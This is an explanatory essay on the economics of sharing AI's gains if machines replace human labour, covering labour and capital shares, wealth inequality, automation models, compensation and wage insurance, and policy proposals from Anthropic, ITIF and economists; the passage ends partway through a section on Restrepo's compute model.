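# Sharing the gains of AI if human labour is no longer needed: what political action can and cannot do

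## How people get a share of what an economy produces

An economy's output is all the goods and services that its people and machines produce in a year. It reaches households through four channels. People earn wages for their work. Owners of shares, savings, buildings and businesses receive dividends, interest, rent and profit. Governments pay pensions and benefits, and run services such as schools. Buyers gain when something gets cheaper to make and its price falls, whether or not they helped make it. Most working-age households live mainly on wages, and governments rely heavily on taxes on wages.

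Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once required human thought, could change the balance among these channels. When a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, the money once paid as wages goes to the machine's owner, unless competition passes it on to customers as lower prices. If machines could do nearly every job, most people would lose their main claim on output, possibly while output was growing fast. Governments and the firms building AI both have a stake in how much output would still reach these people, and in how far that depends on political decisions about taxes, payments and ownership. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, wrote in its economic policy framework that the central challenge is to ensure the gains are widely shared, rather than to stimulate growth.

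### How large each channel is in the United States

Pay for work is by far the largest share of what an economy produces. Employees' wages and benefits make up 51.4% of gross domestic income (all the income from producing the country's output), down from 58% in 1980, according to Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal column by Greg Ip. Corporate profits make up 11.7%, up from 7.2%. The rest is interest, rent, the earnings of the self-employed, taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

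Household income differs slightly because it includes money that governments transfer between people. Interest, dividends and rent make up roughly a fifth of Americans' personal income. Government transfers, mostly Social Security pensions and the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, make up a little under a fifth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) attributed the rise in personal income in December 2025 mainly to transfers and pay. After-tax personal income was then running at about $23 trillion a year, based on the saving figures in the same release. People also benefit from public schools, roads and policing, which are not counted here because nobody receives them as income.

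Gains from lower prices are not listed separately in these accounts, though they can be very large. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of railways. Most of the growth they made possible went to people buying and selling goods that had become cheaper to transport, and much less went to railway engineers or owners. Rising prices can also reduce the value of pay rises. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits in American non-farm businesses rose 4.5%, but only 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.1% over the same year.

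### Labour share, capital share and rent

Economists use "capital" to mean productive things that can be owned, such as machines, buildings, computer chips and robots. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100,000 left each year after paying for flour and electricity, and $65,000 of that goes to the people who bake and serve, its labour share is 65%. The other $35,000 goes to the owner of the ovens, the bank that lent money for them and the landlord, so its capital share is 35%.

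Some of what owners and workers receive is economic rent, a return above what was needed to bring about the investment or activity. Suppose a city opens a metro station next to a coffee kiosk and the owner's profit triples. She would have kept the kiosk open for the old profit, so the increase is economic rent. (The everyday sense of the word, money paid to a landlord, overlaps with this only in part.)

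Textbooks usually put the labour share near two thirds, and for a long time the statistics were close to that. In American business outside farming, the labour share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

How alarming that is depends partly on whether labour's share is measured against gross or net output. The business figure is a share of gross output, some of which is nobody's income because it pays sales taxes and tariffs or replaces worn-out computers and vehicles. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, subtracts depreciation and taxes and finds that labour's share of the remainder is within its historical range. Rough arithmetic supports this finding. Depreciation and taxes take up somewhat under a quarter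 of gross domestic income, so labour's 51.4% of the total is about two thirds of what remains. Self-employment makes the share harder to measure, because there is no clear way to divide self-employed earnings between wages and profits. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared illustrates the problem with his own years as a self-employed musician.

Labour's share of net income is still roughly two thirds, but its share of gross income has fallen. AI can't explain all of that fall. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes drops in the 2000s and another sharp drop after the pandemic, and the earlier drops came long before people used chatbots at work.

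### Who owns what

A shift of income from labour to capital matters largely because people own very different amounts of capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone has exactly one brain and cannot accumulate more, whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Skills vary, but within a fairly narrow range.

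The usual measure of such differences is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If ten people share a cake, the coefficient is 0 when the slices are equal and 0.9 when one person takes the whole cake. In a very large group, one person taking everything would bring it close to 1. The coefficient is calculated as the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding.

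Trammell gives a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. By the definition above, two randomly chosen Americans differ on average in income by 84% of the average income, and in wealth by 150% of the average wealth. Shares in listed companies are even more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of these shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom 50% own 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.9 and probably well above that. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. About half of the wealth of the bottom 50% is real estate, typically the family home.

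Trammell also reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. That looks too high for 2025. The Federal Reserve's latest household survey, as reported in Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*, found a median net worth of $1,700 in the bottom quarter of households. Since that median is above zero, fewer than one household in eight can be at zero or below. The practical difference is small, because $1,700 produces almost no income. The bottom quarter's median had fallen from $3,800 in 2022, while the median for the top tenth rose from about $4.15 million to $4.94 million over the same three years.

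How much this pattern of ownership affects income inequality depends on capital's share of national income. Trammell points out that two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but that this barely affects income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Capital, by comparison, brings in about a third. If that share rose, the distribution of income would look more like the distribution of wealth.

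### Two meanings of "widely shared"

People who want the gains from AI to be widely shared may want everybody, including the poorest, to end up with more than before, or they may want to limit the gap between the richest and the poorest.

In a hypothetical village of ten people, nine earn $40,000 a year each, and the tenth, who owns the mill, earns $240,000. The owner installs robots and output rises sharply. Through cheaper goods or a village dividend, the nine now have the equivalent of $80,000 each, while the owner has $6.48 million. Everyone's living standard has at least doubled, but the owner's income has gone from 6 times a neighbour's to 81 times, and the village's Gini coefficient has risen from 0.3 to 0.8.

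Someone who cares about food, medicine and warm houses could reasonably call this a good outcome. But robots can't make more of everything. Trammell imagines the very rich bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, which could price out a villager on $80,000. He also notes that concentrated capital, unlike concentrated carrot-growing, brings concentrated political and military power, so the mill owner may now decide who sits on the village council.

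The choice of statistic can determine, without anyone noticing, whether a study measures the gap between incomes or the level of the lowest ones. A Gini coefficient stays the same if every income doubles, and it would be 0 in a village where everyone was equally destitute. Growiec and colleagues deliberately use measures of this kind, which ignore growth that raises all incomes in proportion. Their conclusions about which policies work are therefore about the gap, and a policy that does little to narrow it might still raise the lowest incomes considerably.

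### Partial and full replacement

Whether AI lowers the labour share depends on how it combines with human work. Two inputs are complements if plenty of one raises the other's share of income, and substitutes if it lowers that share. Trammell's example of complements is hammers and hands. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one is worth less and hands become more valuable. Self-service tills and cashiers are substitutes, because a supermarket that keeps adding tills spends a shrinking part of its budget on cashiers.

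Growiec and colleagues model an economy in which human thinking (H) and AI together supply the brainwork. In their illustrative version, if each input earns what it contributes, the income of human thinkers relative to that of AI's owners is proportional to (H/AI)^ω. The exponent ω is negative when people and AI are complements and between 0 and 1 when they are substitutes. If both groups start with equal incomes and the quantity of AI grows tenfold while human work stays the same, the human share of their joint income rises from 50% to 91% when ω = −1, but falls to 24% when ω = 0.5.

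Partial replacement means that AI does some necessary tasks alone, while others still require people. In a hospital, for example, software might read every scan and write every letter, while nurses still lift and wash the patients. Full replacement means that AI and robots can do essentially all economically valuable work, so that no production depends on people.

People could still work under full automation. Trammell's definition requires that machines could supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital be abundant. People might still sing or play football for money, and wages might even be very high, but everything people need would be made without their labour.

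### AI and employment in late 2026

AI systems now work as agents that carry out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Automation of physical work is further behind, and Growiec and colleagues think physical work may take longer to replace than mental work. AI is still some way short of fully replacing human labour, and there is little sign of replacement in total employment. US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, which retells a Fortune report, though employers added only 29,000 jobs that month.

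The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a mild slowdown at most.

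Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that in the less exposed jobs (89 is 19% less than 110). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The number leaving changed little, and base pay did not adjust.

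Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

Other researchers have found less effect on employment. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (Olson, 2026) cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no clear link between AI exposure and employment through August 2025. It also cites a New York Fed study in which job postings for exposed roles began to fall relative to others before ChatGPT was released. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely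 to work in exposed occupations. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause of the weaker job market.

The Yale data end ten months before the ADP data, and the gap widened in those months. The Institute gives a good reason not to blame AI for youth unemployment in general, but its argument is weaker against the payroll finding. That finding compares people of the same age in different occupations, and a slump that hit all young workers alike would not open a gap between them. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) take a middle position in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study. They too find a link between exposure and job losses only among younger workers, and they infer a slight effect on overall unemployment.

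The best reason to suspect AI is that the losses among young workers in the payroll study cluster in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in a person's place. Where it mostly helps a person do them, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the occupations using Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Higher interest rates or the spread of remote work would not obviously produce this difference between the two groups.

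## When AI replaces only part of human work

As long as some necessary tasks still need people, wages can keep spreading the gains from AI, and workers may even receive a growing share of them. A hospital whose software reads every scan still needs nurses, so if it wants to treat more patients, it has to compete for them by raising their pay. The people who used to read the scans may earn less for years. The main political task in a partly automated economy is therefore to compensate the workers who lose, out of gains that go largely to other workers.

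### Why scarce human work gains value

A production function is a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of input. The one that Growiec and colleagues use for human work (H) and AI becomes, with equal weights,

Y = (0.5H^ω + 0.5AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where Y is output and ω, as before, is negative for complements.

With ω = −1, this is the formula for an average speed. Suppose a woman walks the first mile of a two-mile trip at 1 mile an hour and takes a bus for the second. She averages 1.82 miles an hour if the bus goes 10 miles an hour, and 1.98 if it goes 100. Her average can never reach 2, because the walk alone takes an hour.

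In the table, her walking speed, which stays at 1, stands for human work, and the speed of the bus stands for AI. Each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The numbers are only illustrative.

| AI | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of AI's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

Suppose a trip combines walking, which stands for human labour, with a bus ride, which stands for AI. Labour's share of income equals the share of the trip's time spent walking. Once the bus is very fast, walking takes up nearly all the time, so walking slightly faster helps a lot and a faster bus hardly helps. AI's owners eventually supply a hundred times as much AI as at the start but earn only about a twenty-fifth as much.

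A real economy would not go that far, because it also needs buildings, vehicles and computer chips. In the full model of Growiec and colleagues, this physical capital keeps a steady share of income in the long run, the share paid for AI itself falls towards zero, and human work gets the rest. AI's share and inequality both rise first, and the rise may last longer when AI does some tasks alone than when it is only a tool that people use.

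The American economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s. A barber cuts hair about as fast now as he would have then, but his pay has risen because the barbershop has to keep him from leaving for an industry where output per worker has risen sharply. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to televisions, and a growing share of spending goes to work that machines have not sped up. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

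### How tight the bottleneck is

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

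Jones has also worked out, with a colleague, how much weak links limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, imagine that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while everything else stays as it was. Output then grows by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (It equals 1/(1 − ω), so the bus trip has σ = 0.5. With s = 0.5 the formula gives 2, the speed that the traveller never quite reaches.)

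Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive labour at a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, their preferred value, automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is 50% if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75. The modest forecasts therefore depend heavily on σ, which economists have to infer from past automation.

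The past fits the theory fairly well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 72% in 2000, while capital's share of income fell from 35% to 33%, so half a century of automation had not reduced labour's share. By 2023, however, machines did 81% of tasks and capital's share had risen to 42%. The task estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic".

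The last few human tasks matter far more than their number suggests. If people kept 5% of tasks forever and machines became infinitely good at the other 95%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If machines took over those tasks too, growth would explode and capital's share of income would rise to 100%.

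It may be hard to tell in advance whether AI will replace all human work or only part of it. When Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not people keep a few tasks permanently. That pace is a strong assumption about AI. When they instead let machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060 under full automation.

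### Which workers lose

A general rise in wages for human work does little for someone whose own work is no longer scarce. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they are paid more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating even 75% of a job's tasks can make the remaining tasks more valuable. Driving is nearly all of an Uber driver's job, so self-driving cars leave very little that the driver can still be paid to do.

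The effect on pay also depends on which tasks the machine takes. When it takes the simple ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises, according to Autor and Thompson (2026) in *Beyond Job Displacement*. If it takes the expert tasks instead, more people qualify for the remaining work, and the added competition lowers pay. Satellite navigation plausibly had this effect on taxi driving, because drivers who had spent years memorising a city's streets now had to compete with anyone who had a licence and a phone. They lost a good income even though the number of jobs did not fall.

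The losses can also come well before the gains. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. At that point the worker loses the task, but the product gets no cheaper. Everyone else benefits only later, as the machine improves in a way the worker would not have. This helps to explain why *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that automation is good for workers only if the machines vastly outperform them. If a company replaces a receptionist with a telephone menu that is barely cheaper and worse at the job, she loses her salary and callers don't benefit.

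The average wage can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If output per worker is $100,000 and labour gets 60% of it, the average wage is $60,000. If automation then raises output per worker to $140,000 and cuts labour's share to 50%, the average wage is $70,000.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that a fall in the labour share usually raises average wages in rich countries. Using American data for 1954 to 2019, it estimates that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth over those years. It finds an effect in the same direction for eleven other industrialised countries.

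The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends on the unit used to measure capital. It includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the result and could even reverse its sign. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power. Their result concerns average pay, which can rise while pay in some sectors falls.

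### Compensation among workers

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, built a model to work out how much it would take to fully compensate those who lose out from AI. The model has three groups of workers. Translators, customer service staff and routine coders do work that AI can do instead. Machine learning engineers and system architects build the AI, and are useful elsewhere too. Doctors, teachers and managers neither build AI nor do work it can take over, but it makes their workplaces more productive.

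An employer won't pay a translator more than it would pay for the AI that produces the same translation. As AI gets better, the price of AI for the same work falls, and the translator's wage falls with it. Engineers' pay rises faster than output, because the AI industry and all other employers compete to hire them. The pay of doctors and teachers rises in line with output.

The table shows results from a simple version of the model, without the doctors and teachers. There are equal numbers of translators and engineers, and only engineers build AI. The last two columns give the tax on engineers' pay that would keep translators at their original wage, and the tax that would give both groups equal pay.

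| AI productivity | Output | Translators' pay | Engineers' pay | Tax to keep translators at 0.50 | Tax to equalise pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

When AI is four times as productive, translators' pay has halved, although output is up by a quarter. A 25% tax on engineers restores the translators' old wage and leaves the engineers with 0.75, which is 50% more than they started with. After that, a government that has promised only that nobody will be worse off can keep lowering the tax rate, because translators can't lose more than the 0.50 they once earned, while engineers' pay keeps rising. If it has promised equal pay, it has to keep raising the rate.

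Retraining does not narrow the wage gap in this model. If some translators become engineers, engineers' wages fall. This makes AI cheaper, which lowers the remaining translators' pay by the same proportion. Jackson and Kanik still consider retraining worthwhile because those who retrain earn the higher wage.

A tax on AI companies' profits cannot always cover workers' losses either. Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls all AI production. It keeps the price up, so AI spreads more slowly and translators' pay falls less. When AI first becomes good enough to compete with people, the company's profits are smaller than the translators' losses, so even a 100% tax on profits cannot cover them. In their simulation, profits exceed losses only once AI is about six times as productive as it was at that point. Until then, some of the money has to come from well-paid workers.

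Compensation is harder in practice than in the model. In the model, people work the same hours whatever the tax rate, so taxes do not reduce output, and anyone who loses a task immediately finds another. Real engineers could respond to higher taxes by retiring early or moving abroad. The competitive version also has no shareholders, though Jackson and Kanik point out that the owners of chips, land and energy would gain in the same way as the engineers and could also be taxed.

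### Insurance and training for displaced workers

In practice, governments help displaced workers mainly with benefits and training. These workers' earnings losses are large and lasting. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan) reports that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s were still earning about 25% less than expected five years later. The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, puts the typical loss for such workers at 15 to 25% of annual earnings for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 in total. People who find similar work lose less, and people who have to change industry or occupation lose much more. AI could make these larger losses more common because it can hit one occupation everywhere at once, leaving displaced workers with few similar jobs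 to move to.

The Hamilton Project also concludes that, without insurance against such losses, these workers have an interest in opposing changes that benefit most other people.

Jacobson and colleagues found that unemployment insurance made up about half of workers' lost earnings, but only for the six months or so that they could collect it. Extending it in bad times seems to do little harm. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits barely discouraged people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. But most of the lifetime loss comes from lower pay in new jobs, which a benefit for people without jobs can't make up.

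Wage insurance partly compensates people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Since the payment depends on taking a new job, it also gives people a reason to take one. Under the American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade, those aged 50 or over can receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Someone who goes from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could get up to $5,000 a year.

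One worry, described in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, is that people might take a poor job because of the subsidy and be stuck on low pay when it ends. Researchers could check this by comparing workers just over the age limit of 50 with those just under it, who are otherwise much alike. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that those eligible for wage insurance were more likely to be in work in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The programme paid for itself. An earlier study of Virginia's records, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and the same programme's training may have similar long-run effects.

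Canada and Germany have also tried wage insurance, but Anthropic describes the evidence there as less encouraging. The American result also concerns older people with a work record. So far, the clearest losses linked to AI are among people in their early twenties, whom firms are not hiring. A graduate who has not found a first job has no previous wage to insure and usually cannot claim unemployment benefit. Anthropic proposes monthly payments that such people could receive after a documented job search.

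Training can also reach these workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public supports those as well as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Anthropic, however, calls the evidence on traditional government programmes mixed. Shorter courses designed for particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly, presumably because they lead to jobs. If weak links set wages, the best courses are those for work that AI can't yet do and that employers already struggle to fill. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) gives nursing and the skilled trades as examples.

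How easily people can move into skilled work affects the whole economy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates an economy in which automation displaces low-skilled work and complements high-skilled work. If automation also makes skills harder to acquire, wears out old equipment quickly and enriches only a few owners, total household consumption is lower than it would be without automation. If AI instead helps people gain skills, consumption rises substantially for the same amount of automation. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the good and bad scenarios, but this is only a rough guess because he chose the key parameters to build the scenarios and did not estimate them.

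### Steering the technology

Governments could also try to steer firms towards building and adopting AI tools that make workers more productive rather than tools that replace them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz are the best-known advocates of this idea. Anthropic cites their work for the claim that steering a technology, or slowing its rollout, makes sense when it causes large disruption and the available ways of redistributing income are imperfect.

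Jackson and Kanik's model shows why the second condition matters. A monopolist who holds back AI limits the fall in translators' pay, so translators are better off with slower progress if they won't be compensated. But holding back AI also lowers output. With compensation, every group of workers does better under competition and fast adoption. The case for steering is therefore strongest where voters do not trust the government to compensate them.

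Anthropic says firms can choose to produce the same output with fewer people or produce more with the same number. It suggests tax credits lasting several years for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, but notes that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. If disruption went beyond what the economy could absorb, Anthropic would support regulating the pace of displacement, provided that the rules applied to every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its market. Brookings reports that some American states are already working on milder measures, including rules that keep a human in the loop and a "right to retraining".

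Steering AI development towards tools that help workers is difficult because officials would have to know in advance which tools those are. The same program can help a senior lawyer and replace her trainee. A coding assistant that helps programmers this year may do their whole job after an upgrade. Steering could still delay job losses, but it would offer workers little protection against a technology that was getting better at everything.

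### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework links these measures to the American unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, with a lot of movement between jobs, it proposes wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, retention credits and investment accounts for everyone.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and add help for the hardest-hit industries, plus basic payments to people whose benefits have run out.
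- Above all historical peaks, it expects long-term income support for a large part of the workforce, paid for from new taxes, although it doesn't yet recommend particular ones.

The United States is still at the bottom of this scale.

Fixing the triggers in advance is useful because Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions of unemployment benefits when the automatic ones came late and unevenly. But the unemployment rate may be the wrong trigger. In Jackson and Kanik's model, translators' pay halves twice and nobody is ever unemployed. Anthropic recognises the problem and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well, but the tiers are still defined by unemployment.

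Anthropic also warns that some of the early measures could do harm if job losses prove lasting, because they strengthen the link between having a job and having an income, which a society with little paid work would need to loosen. Wage insurance and retention credits are probably among these measures, since both give money only where there is a job. That is useful in a recession, but if the jobs never came back, public money would go to the shrinking group of people who still had work, and they and their employers would lobby to keep it. Anthropic expects to phase out some of these tools if conditions move towards the highest tier, but governments often find it hard to end a benefit that voters are used to.

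### The case that no new tax base is needed

Some economists think that even this much preparation is excessive. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after the arrival of industrial machinery, computers and the internet, and that governments can keep relying on wage taxes. It fears that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research and weaken the United States against China.

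ITIF backs this up with a calculation. It starts with a labour share of 57%, a 17% tax rate on labour income and total tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, and assumes that GDP grows at its average rate. For revenue to drop below $4.7 trillion, the labour share would have to fall to 52% after one year, 47% after two or about 21% after ten. ITIF says that such a collapse "borders on implausible".

ITIF judges erosion by total revenue in dollars, which can hide a fall in revenue relative to the economy. ITIF's revenue grows by about 4% in the first year, a rate that includes inflation, so after ten years the economy is roughly half as large again in dollars. Revenue of $4.7 trillion would then be about 11% of GDP, compared with about 17% at the start, yet ITIF would count anything above that level as no erosion. If the labour share fell to 40% over the decade, then on ITIF's assumptions the government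 would be giving up revenue worth nearly 3% of GDP every year, but the dollar total would still have risen by more than a quarter. The Baumol effect would also push up the pay of nurses, teachers and carers, so a government that hires them would need more dollars to provide the same services.

ITIF assumes that income moving from wages to capital is untaxed, which works against its own case because profits and dividends are taxed to some extent. Anthropic points out that effective tax rates are substantially higher on labour than on capital, so the government would recover only part of the lost revenue.

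ITIF also describes the past too favourably. Its figure for the fall in labour's share, an average of only 0.1% a year over 73 years, combines decades of stability with the decline since 2000. Capital's share has risen by nine points in that later period, on Jones and Tonetti's figures, though part of the decline in labour's share reflects faster depreciation. Most displaced workers do find new jobs, as ITIF says, but the Hamilton Project's figures show that those jobs can pay much less. Adjustment can also be very slow. In a survey of economists reported in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, Michael Strain recalled that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution.

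ITIF may well be right about the tax base as long as people and AI are complements. In the bus example, labour's share goes up, and a tax on wages would bring in more money than ever. Displaced workers would still need compensation, but taxes on other people's rising pay could fund it. This assumes that people have new occupations to move into, and that AI can't do those too.

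## When AI replaces nearly all work

Once AI can do new jobs as soon as they appear, no scarce human task is left to push wages up. In the standard economic models, labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Wages could still rise, stay level or fall, depending on how closely AI substitutes for people and what else is scarce.

### What happens to pay

The production function from the last section also covers this case, with a positive ω. At ω = 1 people and AI are perfect substitutes, and the formula becomes a plain average:

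Y = 0.5H + 0.5AI

The woman on the two-mile trip had to walk one of the miles, however fast the bus was. Suppose she instead travels for two hours, one on foot and one by bus. She averages 5.5 miles an hour if the bus goes 10 miles an hour, and 50.5 if it goes 100. Labour's share corresponds to the fraction of the distance she walks, which is 1 mile out of 11 with the slower bus and 1 out of 101 with the faster one.

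| AI | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of AI's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50.00 |

The wage stays at 0.50 because an hour of human work adds the same amount to output no matter how much AI there is. Workers are no poorer than at the start, but they get none of the growth.

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption. With imperfect substitution (ω = 0.5), the wage rises more than fivefold, from 0.50 to 1.04 and then to 2.75, but labour's share of income still falls from 50% to 24% and then to 9%.

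Pay can also fall outright if production needs something that nobody can make more of. Suppose that output also depends on a fixed stock of capital K, such as land, and that its owners receive a third of all income:

Y = K^(1/3) × (0.5H + 0.5AI)^(2/3)

| AI | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of AI's owners | Income of the fixed capital's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
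| 10 | 3.12 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 13.66 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.02 | 4.55 |

Each extra worker a farmer hires for the same field adds less to the harvest than the last. AI is like adding thousands of workers to the field, so the wage falls by almost three quarters while output rises nearly fourteenfold. If capital could grow as fast as the combined work of people and AI, the wage would return to 0.33.

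The speed of automation matters as well as its end point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) If machines take over tasks faster than savers build up capital, wages end up stuck at what one unit of capital produces, and labour's share of income goes to zero. If automation is slightly slower, wages keep growing and labour's share approaches 100%. Two economies that automate at almost the same pace could therefore end up with opposite distributions of income, though the difference might take a very long time to become noticeable.

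The owners of AI software might not keep their gains either. Growiec and colleagues assume that software is useless without chips and robots. Once software can do all the thinking and be copied for almost nothing, hardware limits output. In their model, the income shares of human work and AI software both eventually fall to zero, and all income goes to the owners of physical capital, though software's share may rise sharply first.

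### The cost of copying a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what an employer would pay for work that a computer could also do. He assumes that each kind of work can be replicated with some finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the total amount of compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as growing food, producing energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and academic economics, can stay as it is without holding back growth. As compute becomes plentiful, computers take on all bottleneck work. If people alone did part of it, that part would limit the rest of the economy, so it would be worth moving some compute there.

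From then on, an hour of someone's work is worth the compute it saves. Take an accountant whose work would need five units of compute. If she stays at home, her firm has to take five units from other uses, where each would have produced $8 worth of output an hour. Her work is therefore worth $40 an hour. If the world's stock of compute grows a millionfold, it is still worth $40. With L(s) people of each skill s, Q units of compute in total and A the output from one unit, Restrepo's formula when all work is bottleneck work is

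Y = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of c(s) × L(s))

where c(s) is the compute needed to replicate one person with that skill. This is the plain average from the first table in another form. People's total contribution is fixed, Q is not, and labour's share goes to zero.

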